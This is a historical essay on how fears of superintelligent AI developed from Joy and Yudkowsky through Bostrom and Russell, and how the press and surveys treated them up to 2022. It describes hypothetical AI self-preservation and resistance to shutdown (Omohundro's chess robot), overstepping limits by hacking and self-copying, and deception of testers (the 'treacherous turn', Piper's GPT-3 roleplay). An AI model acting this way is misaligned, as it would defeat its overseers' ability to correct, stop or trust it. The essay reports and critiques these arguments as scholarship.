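Kurzweil's optimism alarmed Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. When they met in a hotel bar in 1998, Kurzweil argued that people would become robots or merge with them. The philosopher John Searle replied that this could not happen, because robots could not be conscious. Kurzweil gave Joy part of his next book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in which he promised near immortality. Joy was most troubled by a passage quoted in the book. According to the passage, people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until society became so complex that switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". Joy turned the page and found that it was by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but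 could not dismiss his reasoning.

In April 2000 Joy set out his fears in the magazine Wired. He grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms, because the products of all three might copy themselves. He warned that a self-copying device, unlike a bomb that explodes once, could multiply out of control, and that a small group might be able to make one. Joy expected computers powerful enough for intelligent robots by about 2030. He also rejected the comfort Moravec had offered, writing that the robots "would in no sense be our children".

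Joy proposed "relinquishment", in which scientists would give up some lines of research, as the United States had unilaterally given up biological weapons. Vinge, by contrast, thought competition made any such restraint useless. Joy admitted that his precedent was imperfect, because companies had strong commercial reasons to develop the new technologies and inspectors would have to intrude on business secrets and privacy.

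In a reply to Joy's essay, John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid recalled the 1950s, when enthusiasts predicted a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists predicted nuclear apocalypse. The comparison is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of either kind, but it is less reassuring about the danger itself, since a nuclear war could have happened. A greater weakness in the essay is that Joy never explains why an intelligent robot would do anything harmful. He worries about the effects of uncontrolled copying, regardless of what the copies were made to do.

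### Yudkowsky and friendly AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky began with hopes closer to Kurzweil's. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later MIRI, to build an advanced AI because he believed it could do enormous good. He already thought that the first machine able to improve itself would have "nearly absolute physical power over our world", as Burden and colleagues quote him. Everything would then depend on whether it was a "Friendly AI", his term for a generally benevolent AI whose actions benefit humanity. In his early design, the machine's main goal would be to become friendlier, and it would revise its idea of friendliness as it learned.

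Yudkowsky next considered whose values a powerful machine should follow. He proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up together longer. The machine would act where these improved wishes agreed. He offered this as a design philosophy, not a blueprint, and left open how much agreement would be enough.

The institute turned from building advanced AI to preventing the harm it might do, though Burden and colleagues could not date the change exactly. Yudkowsky declared most of his own work from before 2002 obsolete. His predictions had moved from salvation towards annihilation because he had become less confident that AI's makers could give it the right goals. His estimate of how powerful it would be had not changed. His best-known sentence on the danger, which appears in LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, is about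 an AI that neither loves nor hates people: "you are made of atoms it can use for something else."

### Omohundro's chess robot

Steve Omohundro supplied the reasoning that Joy's essay lacked. In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), he argued that advanced AI systems of any design would develop certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. At a conference in Memphis in March 2008, he illustrated this with the most harmless goal he could think of, playing chess. He said that a robot built only to play chess would, unless its makers were very careful, behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" (transcript in *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro, 2009).

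The robot has a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number according to how desirable it is (here, the number of games won). For each action, the robot multiplies the utility of every possible result by its probability and adds up the products to get the action's expected utility. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility.

Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games, and its owner tries to unplug it. If it does nothing, it will win none. If it has a 5% chance of stopping the owner, and a failed attempt would leave it no worse off, then resisting is worth 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 games. It therefore resists, and would do so at any chance of success above zero. It resists because it can't win games while it is off, not because it fears death. Omohundro (2013) points out in *Rational agents have universal drives* that nothing in a chess-only utility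 function counts against murder.

By the same reasoning, the chess-playing robot would have reason to copy itself to other machines, so that it could survive the loss of any one of them. It would also have reason to break into computers for processing power to improve its play, and to rob banks for money to buy chess books and tutors. It would resist an owner who wanted to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Forbidding it to improve itself might not help, since an intelligent machine would look for a way around the ban. Omohundro proposed giving such systems cooperative goals and surrounding them with laws and enforcement, as societies do with people.

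Burden and colleagues describe later work by Nate Soares and others on why a simpler remedy, making the robot value being off, is difficult. A robot that values shutdown too little will resist it, while one that values it too much will provoke its operators into pressing the button. If it values shutdown exactly as much as staying on, it can gamble recklessly, because it can force a shutdown whenever the gamble goes badly.

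The conclusion that the robot would fight also assumes that it would lose nothing by failing. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that a machine unsure of winning has a reason to cooperate. If the owner offers the robot enough time to win 600 games in return for good behavior, and a failed revolt would leave it with none, revolting is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 60%. A revolt is therefore more likely when the machine is more powerful and people have less to offer it.

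Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) later stated a more basic objection clearly. A chess program's goals have meaning only within the chess positions it searches. Stopping its owner is not a legal move, so no amount of computing power would lead the program to consider it. This is true of ordinary chess programs, but Omohundro had defined his robot as a system that acts in the world and can foresee the effects of its actions there. His argument gives no reason to fear a chess program, but it does apply to a machine that plans in the real world using a model that includes the possibility of being unplugged.

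### Bostrom puts the argument together

Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, turned these ideas into two general claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The name comes from geometry, where a point can move along one of two perpendicular axes without moving along the other. A superintelligence's final goal could therefore be to count grains of sand or make paperclips.

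Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This is narrower than wisdom, so the thesis does not deny that a wise being would also be good. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Some might call the man irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly. Similarly, even if some moral truths would move anyone who fully grasped them, a machine might plan superbly without grasping them.

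His other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, generalises the chess robot example. Some intermediate aims help with so many final goals that very different agents are likely to share them. Bostrom listed survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He observed that people have no urge to fill in tax returns, but do so to avoid trouble that would interfere with almost anything else they want.

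A modest goal may not prevent this. A machine told to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using more resources to check the count, because each check would slightly raise its confidence. It would stop only if it also had some reason to limit the checking.

*Superintelligence*, the book Bostrom published in 2014, joined the two claims to the idea of an intelligence explosion. Its central argument has five premises:

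1. People may well build a superintelligence.
2. The first one could become powerful enough to overcome all opposition.
3. Intelligence does not fix goals, so it need not care about people.
4. Whatever its goal, it would probably find survival and unlimited resources useful.
5. People need those resources to live, consist of usable matter themselves, and might try to interfere.

The first superintelligence could therefore have the power and a reason to do things that would cause human extinction, unless its makers gave it suitable goals or found a lasting way to control it.

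Bostrom claimed more than that catastrophe could happen. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map, summarizes his thesis as the claim that catastrophe is a "plausible default outcome". Orthogonality cannot establish this, because it shows only that a goal is possible, not that it is likely. Engineers do not pick goals at random, and they would be trying to build something useful. To support the stronger claim, Bostrom said that simple goals, such as calculating digits of pi, are probably easier to build in than human values. In 2014 nobody could test that engineering judgment on a machine of the relevant kind.

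The second premise is also open to dispute. If several machines of similar strength developed at the same time, none could simply take what it wanted, and Shulman's reasons for cooperating would apply to each of them. Bostrom acknowledged in 2012 that rivalry between powerful agents complicated his analysis in ways nobody yet fully understood.

### Why good behavior might prove little

Bostrom used a story to argue that an AI could pass safety tests and still be dangerous once released. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* reprints it from the book. In the story, driverless trucks and military drones cause some accidents at first, but fewer as they become more capable, so people reasonably conclude that smarter machines are safer. Researchers then test a far more general AI in an isolated environment, where it behaves better as its intelligence grows. They release it,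 and disaster follows.

Bostrom called this the "treacherous turn". While a machine is weak, its operators can switch it off or change its goals, so it has reason to please them whatever it actually wants. It loses that reason once it is strong enough to defeat them. Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) had already used the idea, with a program that fakes its own death so it can grow in secret.

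Suppose testers think a machine is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and know that a safe one would always pass their test. If an unsafe one would pass only 10% of the time, a pass raises the odds that the machine is safe to 10 to 1. If an unsafe one can fake good behavior well enough to pass 99% of the time, a pass raises the odds only to about 1.01 to 1. Testing is therefore most informative while machines are still too weak to deceive their testers. But the same reasoning makes the fear hard to refute, because someone who already suspects a capable machine can explain away any amount of good behavior.

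The turn can begin without deceit. Bostrom imagined an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For years it does so by giving useful answers and earning money. Then it becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain would achieve the same goal better.

### Three objections and their replies

The sponsor story also answers the objection that a truly intelligent machine would understand what its makers meant. Bostrom could agree that the AI understands that the sponsor does not want electrodes, but its goal is to make the sponsor happy, not to do what the sponsor wants. The objection does suggest a solution, which is to make the machine's goal refer to what people mean. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition was an attempt at this. Good had suggested something similar in 1982, when he proposed building an ultraintelligent machine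 first and asking it to solve the problems of ethics, but someone would still have to give the machine the goal of acting on the answer.

Other critics doubted that intelligence is one quantity that a machine could have more of. A program that calculates superbly may be hopeless at persuading anyone. Vinge had made a related point himself when he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever produce a human insight. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on a single scale. It requires only that a machine excel at the skills that bring power, such as planning and inventing technology, and he allowed that even a superintelligence might reason poorly in some areas. The objection is stronger against the idea of a sudden leap past humanity, because if abilities develop unevenly, people may see dangerous behavior in machines that are still too limited to get away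 with it.

The most common reason for ignoring the subject was that such machines were too far off to matter. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, replies that safety methods might take even longer to develop than the machines, and that the machines might arrive early. If superintelligence is 50 years away and making it safe takes 60, work on safety should have started ten years ago. This reply is sound but incomplete, because early work may also prepare for the wrong kind of machine. Yudkowsky's discarded designs are one example. Burden and colleagues raise a related doubt about the whole period, when writers treated a superintelligence as a perfect maximiser of expected utility, even though humans are intelligent without being one.

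### A small circle

Much of this discussion took place outside university computer science departments. The engineer Eric Drexler founded the Foresight Institute in the late 1980s to prepare society for nanotechnology, and also wrote about how people might safely confine superhuman machines. From 1991 the Extropians mailing list hosted hundreds of discussions that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later drew on. Its members agreed to keep the early messages private, so historians cannot easily tell who thought of what first. LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky started in 2009, later became one of the main places for such discussions.

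Leading AI researchers examined the argument once during these years, in 2009, when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main American society, had a panel consider whether people might lose control of intelligent machines. In its conclusions, which Yampolskiy quotes, the panel reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". Some people reacted more heatedly. Omohundro (2016) recalled in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that he had expected listeners to start discussing safe designs, but that recordings of his older lectures show people standing up, red in the face and screaming.

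Yampolskiy blames the neglect partly on self-interest, since researchers' careers and funding depended on AI going ahead. He also argues that skill in building AI does not make someone an expert on its safety. Both points are reasonable, but he is a committed advocate who compares some of his opponents to climate-change deniers. A simpler explanation is that the machines of the time worked too poorly to give researchers much reason to worry. Joy, who had designed microprocessors and widely used software, wrote that his own systems were so fragile, and so plainly unable to think, that intelligent machines had always seemed very far away. Works in Progress' *AI from Superintelligence to ChatGPT* (2022) describes the risks as still "a niche concern" when Bostrom's book appeared, because most AI was so feeble.

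## How did the argument reach the mainstream press before 2023?

### Hawking, Musk and a film

In May 2014, shortly before Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, Stuart Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek used a new Hollywood film, *Transcendence*, to raise the same worry in The Independent. Only Russell worked on AI, but the headline of their article, *Stephen Hawking*, attributed it to Hawking alone.

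They wrote that creating AI would be "the biggest event in human history" and might also be the last. Their reasoning came from Good and Vinge, who had argued that a machine cleverer than people could keep improving its own design. They thought humanity was treating AI much as if a superior alien civilisation had announced it would arrive in a few decades and people had replied that they would leave the lights on. The comparison works as a complaint about lack of preparation, but it assumes the aliens will arrive, and many sceptics doubted that superhuman machines were coming any time soon.

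The four complained that hardly anyone did serious research on the problem outside a few non-profit institutes. They named Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI, the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation Tegmark had helped found. When the University of Cambridge (2014) announced the article, it mentioned that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the Cambridge centre's advisory board. The Independent's notes about them listed only their academic posts, books and prizes, so readers could not tell that three of the four were recommending an organisation they advised.

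Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended *Superintelligence* in August 2014, according to City A.M.'s *Elon Musk*, published a few months later. Also that August, he called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" in a tweet quoted in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk*. The book became a New York Times bestseller, with endorsements from Musk and Bill Gates, according to the bioethics site BioEdge.

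Musk made his most famous remarks on 24 October 2014, answering an audience question at an aerospace conference at MIT. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) quotes him as guessing that AI was "probably" humanity's biggest existential threat. The site's headline left out both the guess and the "probably". Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, wrote in Time that Musk had warned "in no uncertain terms". In the same answer, Musk compared AI developers to the man in horror stories who is sure his pentagram and holy water will control the demon he has summoned. He also asked for national or international regulation.

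In its *Newsletter 2015*, the University of Georgia's AI Institute called Musk "arguably the person who touched off the flurry" of articles on AI as a threat. Entrepreneur pointed out that Musk had himself invested in AI companies, including Vicarious.

Hawking returned to the subject that December, when a BBC interviewer asked about the new software he used to speak, which contained a simple form of AI. He said full AI "could spell the end of the human race", because it would redesign itself ever faster while slow biological evolution held people back. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter believed people would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time", but he accepted that a machine cleverer than people might "conceivably" destroy them.

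Early in 2015, Gates told a Reddit user who had asked about superintelligence that he was worried too. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) welcomed him to "the A.I. panic of 2015". Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) objected that none of the three famous men was an AI researcher. That is a good reason to give their opinions little weight as expertise, but not to dismiss the argument, which they had taken from people who had worked on it for years. Good had published the intelligence explosion argument in 1965, but few newspapers had treated it as news until a celebrated physicist and a billionaire repeated it.

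### The open letter of January 2015

The Future of Life Institute wanted the support of AI researchers themselves. From 2 to 4 January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico, which Musk and dozens of others attended, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. An open letter followed on 11 January, and more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers were among the first to sign it, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Cambridge centre CSER. The number of signatories later passed 11,000.

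The Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, is surprisingly mild. The signatories note that AI is making steady progress, hope it might help to end disease and poverty, and recommend research on avoiding "potential pitfalls". They do not mention extinction, superintelligence or loss of control. The closest they come to the fear that AI could threaten humanity is the sentence "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

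The letter was mild enough that people who agreed about little else could sign it. The signers included Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Omohundro, Geoffrey Hinton and the three founders of DeepMind, as well as Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni, two of the most prominent doubters. The letter therefore made safety a respectable subject for AI researchers, but we can't tell from the signatures how many signers feared a catastrophe. The press covered the letter widely. *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) lists coverage by the BBC, the Financial Times, Wired and The Telegraph, among others.

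On 15 January Musk gave the institute $10 million for research. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, added $1,186,000 after deciding that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded in the first round. Nearly 300 teams applied and 37 won grants. Their subjects included machines that learn what people want by watching them, the economic effects of AI, and human control of weapons. Open Philanthropy saw some risk that more attention to the field would bring harmful regulation, but it expected the grants to reduce that risk on balance.

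Some of Musk's grant went to people reporters were already quoting. A New York Times article, reprinted by TimesLIVE as *The real threat computers pose is artificial stupidity, not intelligence* (2015), disclosed that Russell sat on the Future of Life Institute's board and had received part of the grant. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced that Bostrom's institute and the Cambridge centre had won £1 million between them. Grace's *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015) reported $49,310 for AI Impacts, a small research project on the future of AI whose surveys of researchers the press later quoted.

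Given these grants, a reporter who called Russell, Bostrom and the Cambridge centre in 2015 would not have heard three independent opinions. A funder's interest does not make an argument wrong, though, and the grants paid for research rather than articles.

### Thirty years of The New York Times

Coverage was already rising before Musk and Hawking made the fear famous. The evidence comes from *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017), a study of more than three million New York Times articles published from January 1986 to mid-2016. Ethan Fast was at Stanford, and Eric Horvitz was a research director at Microsoft.

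They first searched the articles for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" and found more than 8,000. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 15 cents for each paragraph they judged. Three workers judged each paragraph independently. The total cost of $3,825 implies about 8,500 paragraphs.

Each worker rated how relevant the paragraph was to AI and how pessimistic or optimistic it was, using five-point scales. The worker also ticked which hopes and concerns from a list appeared in it. The hopes included better healthcare and education, and the concerns included lost jobs, military uses and "loss of control", for which Fast and Horvitz gave the example of Skynet from the *Terminator* films. They dropped paragraphs with an average relevance of 3 or less, grouped the rest by article, and divided each year's count by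 the number of articles the newspaper had published that year.

Coverage of AI was lowest in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009, with both optimistic and pessimistic articles multiplying. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one over the thirty years. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled from its 1980s level. Worries about jobs and about machines without ethics also increased, as did hopes for healthcare. Complaints that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988 and then declined.

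The cheerful tone and the growing fear are compatible because Fast and Horvitz measured them separately. They called an article optimistic if its average rating was above 3, and counted it as expressing a concern if at least one paragraph did. A long, enthusiastic report on driverless cars that ended with a worried remark about machines taking over would count towards both trends.

The fear increased from a very low level. Workers marked only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average, so a few articles could change a single year's percentage considerably. Some mentions were probably marked by mistake, because Fast and Horvitz counted a concern even if only one of the three workers marked it.

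They tested that rule on military uses of AI, checking by hand every paragraph that at least one worker had marked. The rule's precision, meaning the share of those paragraphs that did express the concern, was about 81%. If the error rate were the same for loss of control, about 187 of its 231 mentions would be genuine. Requiring two votes raised precision to 100% but caught only 59% of the true cases. The single-vote rule caught 100% of them, but the test guaranteed that result because nobody checked the paragraphs that all three workers had left unmarked.

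Fast and Horvitz used the newspaper as a stand-in for public opinion, which is a stretch because journalists choose what to print. To check this, they trained a program on the workers' answers to recognise talk of losing control, and applied it to every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned "artificial intelligence". The trend resembled the newspaper's. When they inspected 100 posts, the program's precision was 80%. The check suggests that the change was not limited to one newspaper, but Reddit's users were not a representative sample of the public either.

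Fast and Horvitz do not claim to know why coverage took off in 2009. They mention the revival of neural networks, programs that learn from examples through layers of simple connected units, and a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar in California. Horvitz had co-chaired the panel that met there, so he may have helped to start the trend he was studying. The panel was sceptical about the risk of losing control of machines, but a New York Times article from that year, quoted in the study, described the scientists as "impressed and alarmed" and said they were debating limits on research.

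For the years before 1986, Fast and Horvitz had only short summaries of articles. They found 40 that mentioned AI, the earliest from 1977, and 247 that mentioned robots. In the 1950s "robot" usually meant a guided missile, and in the next two decades it often meant a spacecraft. Although Wiener's lecture had made headlines in 1959, the summaries show no continuous history of the fear in the newspaper.

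### "Overpopulation on Mars"

The publicity irritated many people who built AI. Andrew Ng, the chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave the most quoted reply in a February 2015 interview. He compared trying to stop AI from turning evil to "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said evil AI might become a serious problem in hundreds or thousands of years, but that nobody could do useful work on it yet.

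Splinter's *The case against killer robots* sets out Ng's technical reason for doubting the threat. Translation programs had been trained on far more parallel English and Chinese text than any person could read in a lifetime, yet they translated worse than people who had read a fraction of it. Ng inferred that human learning must work very differently and that human-level AI would need new ideas. He thought job losses were the bigger worry. In a written answer in *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he complained that fear of "evil killer AI" was already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom".

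Ng's case for patience depended on a guess about how distant the danger was. By 2022, Piper was writing that translation programs were close to removing the language barrier between the most widely spoken languages on the internet. Ng was also answering a version of the fear in which software becomes conscious or wicked. Russell told The New York Times in 2015 that it was a misunderstanding to think "there is only a threat if there is consciousness".

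LeCun did not rule out the danger. City A.M.'s *Phew! Facebook's AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat* quotes him as saying that people "would have to be very stupid to let that happen". In a February 2016 post that he labelled as not entirely serious, he compared a machine that takes over the world to a car that no competent engineer would build, with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces the post.

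LeCun assumed that engineers would recognise a bad design and reject it. Wiener and Bostrom had worried about designs that look safe until the machine is strong enough for the flaw to matter. Engineers can test a car's brakes at low speed, and the brakes work in much the same way at high speed. The two sides disagreed about whether a machine's obedience carries over in the same way from weak versions to strong ones.

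On 9 March 2016, Ng repeated his remark about Mars at a conference in San Francisco. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) covered his talk. The same day, DeepMind's program AlphaGo won its first game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and it went on to win the match by four games to one. Go had long resisted computers because it has too many possible positions for a program to search them all, so the result made "hundreds of years" sound less safe as a forecast. It was evidence about the speed of progress, but it didn't show whether a more general machine would want to harm anyone.

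### What did Etzioni's poll ask?

Etzioni tried to settle the matter with data. That same month, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers with long records of important work. The survey gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked one question, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

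Eighty fellows replied. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the percentages, from which the numbers of people follow:

| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows and concluded that about 92% considered superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon", as BioEdge reported. His article appeared in MIT Technology Review on 20 September 2016 under a headline stating that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

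Allan Dafoe and Russell replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had not asked his respondents about a threat. Russell had taken part himself and chosen "more than 25 years". By Etzioni's reasoning, this meant Russell did not believe in a danger he had spent years warning about. Bostrom himself thought most experts' forecasts gave too little probability to late arrival dates. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that the same answers could have supported the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

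Their deeper objection was that a distant danger can still deserve attention, as climate change does even though its worst effects are decades away. They also rejected Etzioni's complaint that pessimists overlook the benefits of AI, comparing it to telling nuclear engineers not to study meltdowns because electricity is useful. To warn against confident denial, they cited Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that eminent scientists can be badly wrong about what is possible, but not how often they are, since people rarely retell the cases in which the sceptic was right.

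They were right that the poll measured when a group of experts expected superintelligence, not whether they feared it. Someone who expects it in 30 years and thinks it will probably kill everyone would have given the same answer as someone who expects it in 500 years and looks forward to it. The poll also has a weakness as a measure of expected dates, because 113 of the 193 fellows did not reply. The 74 who answered "more than 25 years" or "never" were 92.5% of those who replied but only 38% of those asked. This makes little difference if the fellows who did not reply thought like those who did, but people who found the question silly may have been less likely to answer it, or more eager to say so.

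None of the poll's 80 respondents expected superintelligence within ten years, so newspaper readers who believed that experts thought it was imminent were mistaken. Dafoe and Russell accepted this and noted that Bostrom had never said it was imminent.

As counter-evidence, they cited an earlier survey in which Bostrom had questioned the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machines would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" for humanity. That question was at least about harm, but the 15% combines ordinary bad outcomes with catastrophe, so it isn't an estimate of catastrophe alone.

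MIT Technology Review told readers that Dafoe taught political science at Yale, but not that he was also a research associate at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. The institute mentioned his role when it announced the reply. Because the reply defended Bostrom, the connection was worth disclosing, though the main point about the missing question doesn't depend on it.

Etzioni answered on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said Bostrom had accepted a private apology. Etzioni did not explain how a question about dates could reveal opinions about danger. All three men agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work.

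### Russell's *Human Compatible*

By June 2018 the debate over whether AI threatened humanity was familiar enough that The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* presented it partly as a quarrel between two billionaires. Russell's book *Human Compatible*, published in October 2019, gave general readers a fuller account. Russell had co-written the field's standard textbook, so his standing in AI was hard to question.

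Russell blamed the way his own field defined success. Engineers give a machine a fixed objective and consider the machine good if it achieves that objective. In a passage that Piper later quoted, Russell described a system with *n* variables whose objective depends on only some of them. Such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Suppose a program runs a factory and its objective counts only output. If more pollution yields even slightly more output, the program will keep raising pollution until something stops it, because its objective gives clean air no value.

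Russell's remedy was to design a machine to satisfy human preferences but have it start out unsure what they are and learn about them from what people do. He argued that such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off, unlike Omohundro's chess robot.

For example, a robot might be considering an action that it thinks is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to its owner. If it goes ahead, the average value is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits for the owner, who knows which case is true, she will allow the good action and switch the robot off before the bad one, so the average is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The robot therefore does best by letting her decide whether to switch it off.

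The advantage depends on the owner's judgment. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 5 − 8*e*, which falls below 2 once she is wrong more than 37.5% of the time. The advantage also disappears if the robot becomes certain of what she wants. Russell's proposal is therefore safest when the machine is least certain of its owner's wishes. People's behavior is also a poor guide to their wishes, since they often do things they regret. Still, Russell had given readers a possible solution as well as a warning.

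LeCun restated the opposite view in Scientific American that autumn. *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019) attributes the urge to dominate to a survival instinct that animals evolved and machines never needed. This is a sensible reply to people who expect machines to be ambitious because humans are, but it does not address Russell's and Omohundro's argument that a machine would protect itself in order to achieve its goal.

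### Did donors pay for the fear?

Most newspapers covered AI risk when a famous person mentioned it. Future Perfect at Vox covered it as a matter of policy, and in October 2019 Piper promised an article on Russell's book within a week. She told an audience of effective altruists that the section's more popular articles reached millions of people, that senators had shared some of its work, and that Barack Obama had recommended a few pieces.

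Piper's account of the section's finances suggests that its charitable donors were not paying for alarm about AI. The Rockefeller Foundation's grant paid for new writers and an editor, let Dylan Matthews give up covering politics, and freed the section from depending on page views. Articles on global health drew few readers beyond a loyal 10,000 or so, while AI did "pretty well". Without grants, Piper said, the section would probably have written more about AI and plant-based meat. If anything, the grants helped the section cover less popular subjects, and readers' curiosity was a stronger commercial reason to write about AI.

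Rockefeller did not renew its grant. James McClave, Animal Charity Evaluators and the BEMC Foundation later funded the section where Piper worked. She said the section would probably refuse direct funding from Open Philanthropy or the Centre for Effective Altruism, because readers might then doubt that its writers were free to say what they thought.

The most embarrassing donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent supporter of effective altruism. His family foundation awarded Future Perfect $200,000 in August 2022, a few months before FTX collapsed and prosecutors charged him with fraud. Mediaite's *Vox Media to Return Most of Grant it Got From Disgraced FTX* reported that the grant was for a project on obstacles to technological progress, a subject nearly the opposite of AI risk. In Defector's *Sam Bankman-Fried Is Where Media Patronage Was Always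 Headed*, a Vox spokesperson said that the section had spent $14,000 and would give the rest to a fund for the victims if one was created. Defector harshly criticised news organisations that depend on billionaires' money, but it rejected the charge that Bankman-Fried had bought their coverage.

The beliefs that Piper and her colleagues already shared explain more than the money does.

### On the eve of ChatGPT

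In November 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Piper published another long article for Vox, *AI experts are increasingly afraid of what they're creating*. In 2018 her examples had been programs that exploited bugs in games. This time, she used GPT-3, an OpenAI program that generates text, to write most of her first paragraph.

She explained that the newest systems had improved mainly because companies had made them bigger, with more data and computing power, and that nobody had yet found the limit of this method. Understanding had not kept up, and engineers often did not know why a small change made a system better. She therefore worried about fixes that improve a system's outward behavior without changing its aims. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, had argued that such training would push an AI to look as good as possible to researchers while "knowingly disregarding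 their intent" whenever that earned more reward. In this version of Bostrom's treacherous turn, the training itself would teach the AI to deceive.

Piper illustrated the idea by asking GPT-3 to play an AI bent on taking over humanity and to put its "real thoughts" in brackets. When offered a job teaching struggling readers, it accepted politely and added in brackets that it could use the children's data to learn how to control people. Piper noted that GPT-3 was following her instructions, not plotting. The exchange showed that a program could produce a reassuring answer alongside a hostile explanation when asked, but gave no evidence that any system did so unprompted.

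To explain why AI differed from other dangerous technologies, she quoted Joseph Carlsmith, also of Open Philanthropy. He wrote that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but "isn't trying to not get cleaned up", whereas an AI with bad goals would resist. The comparison describes the fear accurately, but it assumes the disputed point, that such a system would pursue goals against people's wishes.

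Piper's article didn't support its headline's claim that experts were "increasingly" afraid, which would have required figures from at least two dates. She gave only one survey, from the summer of 2022. It found a striking level of worry, with 48% of the machine-learning researchers who replied seeing at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. She also repeated a mistake from her 2018 explainer by attributing Turing's line about machines taking control to his 1950 paper.

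*New AI risk intro from Vox*, a post on the effective altruists' online forum, called the article one of the best introductions for people who knew little about AI. But it objected to her claim that professors were tearing their hair out over AI-written essays, because the source she linked to only described how students might cheat in theory.

Current Affairs' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do To Us?* (2022) discussed Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google had fired that year after he said publicly that its chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Experts dismissed the claim, but the article described his conversation with the program as extremely sophisticated. In *Our Future Artificial Intelligence Overlords Need a Resistance Movement*, the columnist Parmy Olson asked whether people might remember 2022 as the year AI took a step towards destroying the human species, though she conceded that this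 sounded "hyperbolic and ridiculous".

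## What did surveys of the public find before 2023?

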